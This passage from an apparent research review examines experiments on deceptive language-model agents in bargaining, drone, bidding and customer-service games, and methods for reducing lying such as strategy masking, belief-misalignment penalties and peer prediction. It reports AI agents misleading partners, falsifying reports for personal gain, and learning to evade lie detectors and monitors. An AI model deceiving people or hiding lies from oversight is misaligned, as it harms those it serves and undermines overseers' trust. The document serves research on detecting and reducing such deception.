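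Two additions to the game would help explain the other broken declarations. Asking each agent for a private plan just before it declares would separate lies from changes of mind, as in the repeated games described earlier. In some runs, the simulator could also collect declarations without delivering them. If agents broke just as many when nobody received them, misleading the neighbours would be an unlikely motive.

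Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, also define deception as a departure from a publicly announced action, but in games that agents play only once, so a change of circumstance between rounds cannot explain the departure. The departure still does not show what the agent intended when it made the announcement.

Bhandary and colleagues deceived the agents by telling them that they could restore the biosphere. An agent that repeated this claim to a neighbour would have made a false report without lying.

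### Rules that require an announcement

Communication rules can also affect what kind of deception an experimenter finds. In the repeated games with private plans, Shi and colleagues required every agent to make an announcement, so an agent that would otherwise have stayed silent had to either tell the truth or lie.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* whether the premeditation in such studies came from the agents or from the protocol. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation where they could say what they liked or stay silent. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. The groups had aligned goals, competing goals or a mixture.

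| Goals | Deceptive messages | Premeditated rounds for each impulsive one |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 19.31% | – |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 4.01 |

The ratios mean that about 19% of these rounds were premeditated in aligned groups and about 80% in competitive ones. Surprisingly, agents with aligned goals sent the largest share of deceptive messages. The gap grew from 0.65 to 2.22 standard deviations when Shi and colleagues counted deception per opportunity to speak, because competitive agents withdrew from communication and hoarded resources.

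The choice of denominator affects how deceptive each group appears. Suppose each group has 100 opportunities to send a message, and aligned agents use 90 of them while competitive agents use 30. At the rates in the table, aligned agents would send about 26 deceptive messages and competitive agents about 6. The aligned agents would seem only slightly more deceptive per message but about four times as deceptive per opportunity. Neither measure would show what information the competitive agents withheld by not sending messages.

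In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, depending on the group, agents sent no deceptive message because they had planned to withhold information. Some of this silence might have become false announcements if the rules had required agents to speak. But competitive agents still premeditated when they were free to stay silent, so premeditation does not require compulsory announcements, though these may determine the form it takes.

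The comparison with the earlier games does not isolate the effect of the protocol, because the game, the prompts and the model also changed. A direct test would run the resource simulation with announcements compulsory, optional or impossible, and count both planned withholding and false messages in each version. Fabrication also became two to seven times as common from early to late rounds. Shi and colleagues found that it rose as the settlement's resources ran down, but because this happened over time, the effects of depletion and time are hard to distinguish. Keeping resources constant in some runs would separate them.

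### Goals that make a lie free

A conflict of interest can be hard to spot when agents share a goal. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two simulated drones explore a grid. In each round, a coordinator sends four cells to the first drone, which has access to their values. That drone reports the values to its partner, which has no other source of information. The partner picks a cell, and then the first drone picks from the rest. Both drones try to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

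In eight trials of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 reported values were false, or 56%. Every trial included false reports.

These goals reward lying without requiring it. In one round, the best two cells were worth 2 points and 1 point. If the first drone had been honest, its partner would presumably have taken the 2 and left it the 1. Instead, it reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2. The partner took the 1, leaving the 2 for the first drone. The team scored 3 points either way, so the lie served the drone's secondary goal without hurting the primary one.

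Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe this trial round by round. In all four rounds, the partner chose a cell worth 1 that the first drone had reported as a 2. Random errors would be unlikely to favour the first drone so consistently. The pattern also helps explain the overall rate of 56%, since swapping two cells' values makes two of the four reports false. That rate therefore measures how often individual values were wrong, not the number of separate attempts to deceive.

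The secondary goal is the most likely source of the misreporting, but the experiment has no version without it. If drones whose only goal was the team's score reported honestly, the secondary goal would be responsible. If they still misreported, the cause might be the prompt's wording or the model's existing tendencies. Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe the first drone as able to report values faithfully or "strategically distort them". Anyone reusing the experiment should check that the drone's own prompt does not mention this choice, because a model could interpret it as permission to lie.

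### Whether rewarding profit teaches lying

A language model may already have learned to lie from human text. To show that a reward taught it to lie, an experimenter therefore has to measure its lying in the same situations before and after training with that reward.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) made this comparison using agents that haggle over everyday goods. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each round, both send a message and name a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and each earns the difference between that price and its own limit. If they never agree, both earn nothing.

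Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the agents' honesty about their limits on a scale from 0 to 4. An outright lie scores 0, a misleading statement 1, and withholding information without misleading 2. In games where only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for each of the five models tested. In one game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a minimum of $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it could not go below $2.30. None of the models had received bargaining training and the prompt did not mention lying, so they were already willing to mislead when they had something to gain.

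Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as either the buyer or the seller, against an untrained copy. They rewarded it only for its share of the available gains from trade. They used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each update in different ways. The table shows the changes from the untrained model, measured on the same items with the same price limits. Prices are given as fractions of the gap between the two limits. The honesty scores come from games in which neither side knew the other's limit, so the judge could rate both.

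| Trained side | Method | Price shift in its favour | Its honesty | Untrained partner's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | −0.85 | +0.20 |

The price shifts come from games where the trained side knew both limits, as it did in training. Each side got better prices after training, and the judge rated it less honest. The untrained partner is a control, because anything that made the judge harsher in general should have lowered the partner's score too. In three of the four cases, the partner's score changed enough less than the trained agent's to suggest an effect specific to the trained agent. The result is less clear for the buyer trained by CISPO, because the partner's honesty fell by more than half as much as the buyer's.

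It is also unclear how much of the decline was lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that trained agents still wrote bland, friendly messages but named more aggressive prices. In one example, a trained seller whose minimum was $4.52 wrote that it wanted a fair price for both sides and asked for $7.00. The untrained seller wrote much the same but asked for $5.50. The judge gave the trained seller 0 for honesty and the untrained one 2. The trained seller's opening message made no claim about its minimum, and a high asking price is not in itself a lie. A later message may have justified the score, but the judge may also have treated hard bargaining as dishonesty. Judging the messages with the prices removed would help to separate lying from hard bargaining.

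The study also lacks the control suggested earlier for hidden-role games, a second copy of the model trained for the same time with a different reward. Suppose a model lies in 30% of games before training and 42% after training on profit, while a second copy lies in 38% after the same amount of training on closing deals at any price. Lying rises by 12 percentage points after training on profit, but 8 of those points also appear without a reward for profit. The difference between the rewards can account for only the remaining 4.

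### Why another study found no clear increase

KnownLieBench also reports training Llama 3.1 8B in ways that favoured the company. One version rewarded the outcome the company preferred, and another favoured conversations that the judge had classed as containing a lie. The training used two offline methods, which learn from conversations collected in advance, and GRPO, which learns from new ones.

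| Training signal | Method | Lying before | Lying after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's preferred outcome | Fine-tuning on the best conversations | 51% | 52% | −8 to +9 |
| Company's preferred outcome | Learning from preferred pairs | 51% | 50% | −8 to +8 |
| Company's preferred outcome | GRPO | 51% | 53% | −6 to +10 |
| Conversations containing a lie | Fine-tuning on the best conversations | 47% | 52% | −4 to +13 |
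| Conversations containing a lie | Learning from preferred pairs | 47% | 55% | −1 to +15 |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero, but the intervals include increases of 8 to 15 points. The results therefore contradict the bargaining study less sharply than they might seem to.

The two studies could differ for several reasons. The bargaining agents trained for much longer. Each GRPO update used 64 bargaining scenarios with 16 attempts at each, and a run lasted up to a day on eight processors. The customer-service model trained for only 50 steps of GRPO in small batches. It also had few successes to learn from, because the untrained model reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of conversations.

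The rewards also gave the agents different incentives to mislead. A bargaining agent earns nothing unless its partner accepts a price, so it benefits from messages that change the partner's mind. A customer-service agent chooses the outcome itself and can apparently issue store credit without convincing the customer. If so, a reward for that outcome does not particularly favour lying. An experiment that required the customer to agree could test this.

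Finally, the studies measured different things. KnownLieBench counts conversations that contain a false claim, while the bargaining judge scores how misleading an agent is overall. An agent that went from withholding information to hinting at a false limit could lose a full point in the bargaining study without raising its KnownLieBench count.

Llama 3.1 8B could also lie to customers without any of this training, and did so in 94% to 98% of conversations when ordered to deceive. A reward might make such a model lie more often, but the increase would not show that it had learned a new skill. Before claiming that training taught a model a particular deception, an experimenter should check whether the model could produce it on request before that training.

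### Selecting strategies that win

Agents can also change while their weights stay fixed. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two language models compete for a client's business in 50 scenarios. In one, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both requirements. After a session, an agent reviewed the result and rewrote its own instructions once.

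The table shows two of the six models when the prompt neither permitted nor forbade deception.

| Model | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Sessions won, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% / 98% | 6% / 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% / 94% | 8% / 44% |

Across the six models, the share of sessions with a false claim ranged from 84% to 94% before the rewriting and from 90% to 98% after it. Most of the deception was there from the start, so it must have come mainly from the models' earlier training, the prompt and a scenario in which honest bidders had to admit a serious weakness. Ying and colleagues interpret the small later increase as a drift towards deception under competitive pressure.

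The rise in wins is also hard to interpret. The "before" results match those from a format in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that format, the two bidders together won at most 12% of sessions when the prompt did not mention deception, compared with all sessions in a debate format. The rewriting followed a five-round session, so if Ying and colleagues tested the revised agents in a similar format, much of the increase may have come from the format. Testing both versions of an agent in the same format against the same opponents would settle whether it did.

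The title and conclusions refer to evolution, but the experiment had no population in which successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that rare honest agents could not outcompete a population of deceivers. Testing that would require adding a few honest bidders to such a population and seeing whether their share grew over many generations.

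Ying and colleagues also found that strategies developed when deception was encouraged worked better in new scenarios than those developed when honesty was encouraged. Qwen, for example, won all its sessions with the deceptive strategy and 67% with the honest one. These agents had permission to lie from the start, and the prompt for the deceptive strategy told them ethics came second to winning. The result suggests deception can work well against this client, but it is not evidence that agents would adopt it unprompted.

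### A procedure for tracing the source

The checks are best done in order, because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary.

1. **Confirm that the messages are lies.** Establish what they mean and what the agent believed when it sent them. Set aside mistakes, conventions and changes of plan.
2. **Read everything the designers supplied.** Look for orders, roles, sample lies, menus of false statements and reward terms that favour false beliefs. If any of these calls for the lie, the deception is designed.
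3. **Remove permission.** Delete any statement that lying is allowed, along with phrases such as "by any means", and run the same game again.
4. **Remove the benefit.** Change the payoffs so that the lie earns nothing extra, and leave the rest of the game alone. In games where agents learn from reward, train them again from the same starting point.
5. **Change the communication rules.** Let agents stay silent, and remove any stage that invites them to plan one thing and announce another. Count withholding as well as false messages.
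6. **Compare trained agents with their starting point.** Test them before and after training, and train another copy for the same time with a reward that does not favour lying.

If lying falls after one of these changes, the feature that was changed contributed to it. Other features may contribute too, so experimenters should restore each one before testing the next, and test combinations where they can. If agents still lie after both the permission and the benefit are removed, experimenters should next suspect habits from earlier training and errors in measuring what the agents believe.

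The consensus game passes most of these checks. Nothing in its design required agents to lie. They could stay silent instead, and lying became common only when conformity made up more than half of the reward. The networks also had no human text to learn deceit from. The lying was therefore emergent, although the conformity reward was designed. The main remaining doubt is about step 1, because the belief head may misread some agents.

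The table applies the procedure to the main studies.

| Study | Did the designers order or permit lying? | Most useful comparison | Likely source of the dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Agents Agree?* | They assigned a malicious role | The same group without the role | The assigned role |
| KnownLieBench, ordered version | They ordered it and gave examples | 69% with the order, about 24% with the incentive | Mostly the order |
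| KnownLieBench, incentive version | No order to lie, but the refund note said "by any means" | About 24% with the incentive, at most 2.1% in the control | The incentive and the order to avoid refunds, not yet separated |
| Sustainability game (Bhandary and colleagues) | They permitted it in some runs | 65% of declarations broken with permission, 44% without | Permission for much of the difference; the rest includes changes of mind |
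| Resource simulation (Shi and colleagues) | No | Aligned, mixed and competitive goals | Goals affect the form of deception; the effect of compulsory announcements is untested |
| Drone reports (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) | The stated goals did not call for it | None without the personal goal | Probably the personal goal |
| Bargaining (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | No | Before and after training, with an untrained partner | Already present before training; rewarding profit probably increased it |
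| Bidding (Ying and colleagues) | Not in the default version | Before and after one rewriting | Mostly the original model, prompt and scenario |
| Consensus game (Seier and colleagues) | No | Populations trained with different reward weightings | The designed reward for conformity |

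## Changing rewards and training to make agents more honest

Penalising lies can make agents silent instead of honest. In the earlier example from the consensus game, a confident agent whose neighbours mostly disagree with it earns 0.022 by lying at α = 0.2, nothing by staying silent and a negative reward by answering honestly. A penalty above 0.022 would stop the lie, but no penalty on lying, however large, would make the agent report its belief, because silence would still earn more than honesty. Penalties for lying therefore work best where an honest option earns nearly as much reward as the lie.

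### Penalising lies in Coup

The card game Coup seems to offer such options. Each player starts with two hidden cards, and each card allows certain actions. The Duke, for example, lets a player take three coins. Players can claim a card they don't hold, and anyone can challenge the claim. If the claim is false, the claimant loses a card, and if it is true, the challenger loses one. The last player with any cards wins.

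Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, divided the reward for playing Coup into four parts. An agent earns 10 points for winning the game (Win) and 1 point each for exposing an opponent's lie (Challenge), getting away with a lie (Lie) and provoking a mistaken challenge (Bait). For every possible action, the agent's network estimates how much of each reward will eventually follow. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

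m₁Q(Win) + m₂Q(Challenge) + m₃Q(Lie) + m₄Q(Bait).

The Qs are the four estimates, and the ms are the weights that make up the strategy mask. A weight of 0 makes the agent ignore a reward, and a negative weight turns the reward into a penalty. Experimenters can change these weights without retraining the network.

In this invented example, the Win weight is 1 and the Challenge and Bait weights are 0.

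| Action | Win estimate | Lie estimate | Total, Lie weight 0 | Total, Lie weight 1 | Total, Lie weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claim the Duke and take three coins | 5.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Take one coin, which needs no card | 4.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The agent lies at weights of 0 and 1 but takes the honest action at −1, which lowers its Win estimate by only 0.2. If the false claim had a Win estimate of 6, the agent would still lie at −1.

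Keane and colleagues trained an agent only to win and then varied its Lie weight from −5 to 5, playing 5,000 games of Coup at each setting. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies. Higher weights produced more lies and fewer wins. At negative weights, the agent hardly ever lied and won almost as often as before. Keane and colleagues suggest that lying helps in only a few situations in Coup, so an agent that stops lying has to change few of its actions.

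The choice of opponents may also have made honesty seem less of a disadvantage than it is. The opponents came from a fixed pool of trained agents, so they could not learn that this agent had stopped lying. An honest player gains when opponents wrongly challenge it, but opponents that learned to trust its claims would stop making that mistake. Keane and colleagues repeated the test with the opponents that each version of the agent found hardest to beat. Win rates fell overall, but the pattern was similar. These opponents could not learn either, so a better test would train opponents against the honest agent.

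One of the paper's tables seems to conflict with its text. Keane and colleagues write that an agent trained to win and lie got most of its reward from winning and lying, and that an agent trained to win and challenge got most of its reward from winning and challenging. In the table, the first agent gets 7.4% of its reward from lying and 9.1% from challenging, while the second gets 9.1% from lying and only 0.8% from challenging. Swapping the headings of these two columns would resolve the conflict, so they may be mislabelled. The experiment on penalising lies used a different agent.

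Strategy masking has two requirements that many other settings don't meet. First, the agent must learn value estimates, as the Coup agent did. Keane and colleagues do not know how to extend the method to agents that learn a policy directly, such as those in the consensus game. Second, lies must be unambiguous. A simulator of Coup can compare every claim with the player's cards, but a simulator of the consensus game would have to rely on a belief head, which may be wrong about what the agent believes.

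### Penalising false beliefs in the listener

An alternative is to penalise an agent for what its listener ends up believing. This doesn't require judging which statements are lies, and it can discourage misleading statements that are literally true.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment:

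(‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖) / n.

Here φ lists the true facts as zeros and ones, b_start and b_end are the probabilities the listener assigns to those facts before and after the conversation, and n is the number of messages the speaker sends. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. A positive score means the conversation left the listener further from the truth.

Suppose a house is near a school but has no garden, and a buyer initially gives each feature a probability of 0.5. The buyer's total error is 1. After four messages from the seller, the buyer is 90% sure there is a garden and still undecided about the school. The error is now 0.9 + 0.5, or 1.4. The seller's score is the increase in error divided by the number of messages, which is 0.4/4, or 0.1.

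If the seller had also truthfully convinced the buyer that there was a school nearby, the error would have been 0.9 + 0.1, or 1, and the score would have been zero. A seller can therefore offset a lie about one feature with the truth about another. Saying nothing also scores zero if the buyer's beliefs stay the same, so the measure does not penalise withholding information. Scoring each feature separately would reveal the lie about the garden.

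Abdulhai and colleagues compared belief misalignment with human ratings of 60 dialogues. It correlated with the ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. They also tested eight language models in four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over items. Without instructions to deceive, the models were deceptive in about 26% of turns. This figure matches the average share of messages that another language model judged deceptive, so it does not appear to have been measured using belief misalignment.

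They then trained Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on the house-selling task. The training covered whole conversations because a seller can create a false impression gradually, without any single message being very misleading. The table shows some of the results, with belief misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1. KTO trains the model on dialogues marked as good or bad, while PPO trains it on new dialogues it produces during training.

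| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, the standard version trained to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for task success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

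The PPO model's misalignment was 77.6% lower than the standard Instruct version's and 74% lower than that of the model it was trained from. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in task performance as insignificant, but the PPO model's reward was about a quarter lower than either model's. Honesty may not have caused all of this loss, because the KTO model trained only for task success got the same reward, 0.40. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment less but left the task reward unchanged, so it may be the better choice where task success matters.

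Asking a model to be truthful was less reliable than training it. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to be truthful, its misalignment was 0.75, compared with 0.67 on the same task without the request.

The main weakness is the simulated listener. It had no reason to suspect deception, and another language model estimated its beliefs. A seller could learn to give this listener accurate beliefs while still misleading people who draw different conclusions from the same words. The training also covered only one task. Testing the trained seller on human buyers and in the other three tasks would show how well its honesty generalizes. In another setting, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that training customer-service agents for honesty significantly reduced their deception.

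### Rewarding reports when nobody knows the truth

Both of these remedies require someone to know the truth during training. When nobody does, rewarding agents for agreeing with one another can recreate the problem in the consensus game. Peer prediction instead scores each agent on how its reports relate to those of its peers, using a formula that rewards honesty.

Suppose two agents check a series of statements, half of which are false. Each agent catches 40% of the false statements, independently of the other, and never rejects a true one. An agent that catches a false statement is certain that it is false, but knows that its partner will probably miss it. If the agents are rewarded for agreeing, the agent that caught the false statement does better by saying "true".

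Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, introduced a score that avoids this. The designer splits the statements into two sets and, for each set, counts how often the agents give each pair of answers. The determinant for a set is

D = (both say "true") × (both say "false") − (only the first says "true") × (only the second says "true").

Each agent's score is the determinant for one set of statements multiplied by the determinant for the other. The table shows how often the agents agree and their expected score when each set has four statements. A reversed agent says "true" for "false" and vice versa.

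| First agent | Second agent | Agreement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 76% | 0.23 |
| Honest | Always says "true" | 80% | 0 |
| Always says "true" | Always says "true" | 100% | 0 |
| Honest | Reversed | 24% | 0.23 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 76% | 0.23 |

When agents are rewarded for agreeing, either agent gains by abandoning honesty, and they do best when both always say "true". Under Kong's score, an agent that always gives the same answer scores zero, because its answers carry no information. Hiding half of the errors it caught would reduce an agent's expected score from 0.23 to 0.06.

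The last two rows show that honest answers and answers in a reversed code get the same score, so the designer still has to specify what each answer means.

Kong's proof that honesty gives the highest expected score assumes that the statements are similar in advance and independent, that an agent uses the same reporting rule for all of them, and that agents base their reports on their private evidence. Kong warns that participants might collude by answering according to the first letter of each question. If the letters divided the statements evenly, the two agents in the example would always agree and their expected score would be 9, almost 40 times their expected score for honest reports. Agents trained together for long enough might discover such a cue.

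The score also doesn't reward agents for leaving an existing false consensus. If one agent always says "true", the other earns nothing whatever it does. A population that already conforms might therefore need some other push towards honesty before the score could help.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied Kong's score to language models. One model answers questions and three others judge whether the answers are correct. Each judge's score is used to adjust how likely it is to say "correct" or "incorrect", but the models' weights stay fixed. The proof adds the assumption that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, which may fail if the judges learned from similar text. The proof that repeated updates lead to honesty also assumes that the judges start close to a truthful policy, so it does not cover judges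 that already lie.

The method raised the accuracy of the judges' majority vote from 60% to 71% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy rose from 18% to 23%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The judges' answers became more accurate on most of the tests, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the judges had believed their earlier wrong answers, so the results do not show that the judges became more honest.

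Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, provide more direct evidence by using peer prediction to repair a model that had become less truthful. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The second model's score is

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

For example, if the second answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.92. An informative answer helps the expert predict other informed models' answers, including their likely mistakes.

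Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the truthfulness the model had lost through earlier malicious fine-tuning, even when the expert had only 135 million weights. A language model that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

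In theory, honesty is an equilibrium under this score when all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is still close to an equilibrium when those beliefs differ, as long as the differences are limited and the group of models and experts is large and varied. However, their experiment scored the answers in advance, so the model had little chance to learn to exploit the scoring. Training it for longer on new answers would test whether the score still rewards honesty when the model has that chance.

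### Giving reliable sources more weight

Peer prediction can fail when most sources share the same bias. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) address this with Epistemic Source Alignment, which judges sources by occasional checks against known facts instead of by agreement with the majority. The method protects an agent that learns from other agents' or people's ratings of its behaviour.

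The learner starts by giving every source equal weight. When a check is available, it multiplies the weight of each source by

exp(−η × |source's rating − result of the check|),

where η controls how quickly trust changes. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Ghasemi and Crowley made 80% of the sources biased. The biased sources rated visiting a candy square +10, though its true value was −0.1, and stepping into lava −1, though its true value was −50. Averaging all the ratings would make the candy seem worth about 8. The median would be 10, because most sources were biased.

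The learner could check the sources' ratings for lava but not for candy. A single step into lava reveals an error of 49 in each biased source. If η is 0.5, that error reduces the source's weight almost to zero, so the learner also stops relying on that source's ratings for candy. In the experiment, agents that used the average or the median kept going for the candy, while the agent that checked its sources learned to avoid the lava.

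In a simpler choice task, a standard method that estimates reliability from agreement worked well when 20% of sources were biased but failed when 60% were. Epistemic Source Alignment worked in both cases. It still needs some truthful sources that fit the checks better than the biased ones do. A source that rated lava accurately but lied about candy would keep its weight. Designers also have to write the checks by hand, which Ghasemi and Crowley consider the method's main limitation.

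The method can encourage honesty in sources that seek influence. Ghasemi and Crowley proved that a source whose average bias is more than twice the typical error of the checks will lose its influence. In an experiment with sources designed to regain influence by adjusting their bias, the bias fell almost to zero. But an agent rewarded for matching its neighbours might keep lying even if its answers had no influence.

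The rule for updating trust also matters. In *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, Eger (2018) studied agents that average one another's opinions and learn the truth after each topic. They increase their trust in anyone whose opinion was close to the truth, but do not reduce it when a source is wrong. A biased source that is sometimes right can therefore keep gaining trust, whereas under Epistemic Source Alignment its errors would count against it. When some of Eger's agents start with biased opinions, the group generally settles on a mixture of biased and unbiased views, which can be far from the truth if enough agents are biased.

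### Whether agents learn to hide their lies

An agent penalised for detected lies can avoid the penalty either by not lying or by lying in ways the detector misses. The second possibility is the main objection to training against lie detectors, because the agent could appear honest while remaining deceptive.

The same problem could arise in the consensus game if designers penalised agents for contradicting their belief heads. An agent could avoid the penalty by answering truthfully or staying silent, but its network might also learn to represent the agent's information in a form that the belief head cannot decode. The measured number of liars would then fall even though agents still gave false answers that contradicted their evidence.

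According to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, training language models against a deception detector can leave them honest or teach them to evade it. Evasion occurred even in a realistic coding task where the models had learned to cheat without being told to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises related work in which models learned to evade monitors of their written reasoning or internal activity. That related work also found that limiting how far training changes the model, or giving the detector's penalty a suitable weight, can prevent this.

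Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested a less direct method. They used their detector, a probe, only to help label pairs of answers before reinforcement learning, not to score the model during it. The probe sent suspicious pairs to a careful reviewer and the rest to a cheaper one that was easy to fool. A second model learned from the reviewers' labels which answers to reward.

The labels still favoured lies that the detector missed. In the simulation, the reviewers preferred a detected lie to the truth only 12% of the time, but an undetected lie 73% of the time. A model that could tell which lies would escape detection would therefore have an incentive to tell them. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers after training for a model with one billion weights and 14% for one with 405 billion. Retraining the probe on the trained models did not change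 the results much, which suggests that the models had not simply changed their internal activity to escape the original probe.

The method depends on training the detector on examples similar to the answers it will check. When the examples differed, the detector wrongly flagged so many honest answers that Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues considered it impractical. A model penalised for honest answers might learn to avoid a subject altogether.

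A detector that accurately identifies existing lies may still fail against training designed to defeat it. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests detectors on 13 models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour, but leaves training against the detectors to future work. Experimenters who use a detector in training should therefore keep a different measure for testing. In the consensus game, they could use the test suggested earlier, in which a few agents know the right answer. If the belief head found fewer liars after training but these informed agents repeated a false majority view as often as before, the training would have made the lies harder to detect without making the agents more honest.

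### Reducing the reward for agreement

Raising α avoids this problem in the consensus game because it removes the reason to lie without relying on a detector. Seier and colleagues found few liars above α = 0.5. However, a modest increase may only turn lies into silence, and removing conformity altogether would lose its benefits on the Hadza network.

Designers who want to keep the conformity reward could raise the reward for silence instead, but this would suppress honest answers as well as lies. If silence earned 0.03 a step, the agent at the start of this section would no longer lie at α = 0.2, because lying would earn only 0.022. At α = 0.8, the same agent would earn 0.022 by answering honestly, so it would stay silent there too. An agent rewarded only for accuracy would have to be 77% sure before speaking, instead of 67%.

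Raising the penalty for wrong or mismatched answers also makes silence more attractive. Seier and colleagues varied this penalty and reported its effect on accuracy but not on lying. Experimenters could hold α at 0.2, vary the reward for silence, and count lies, honest answers and withheld beliefs separately.

Designers could also ask each agent for two answers: a public one that earns the usual reward, and one hidden from the other agents that earns only the accuracy reward. Because the hidden answer could not affect agreement, an agent would do best to report its belief whenever it was more than two-thirds sure. Its neighbours would still see the public answers, some of them false, so the group might remain poorly informed. But anyone who collected the hidden answers would learn what the agents believed without reading it from their networks.
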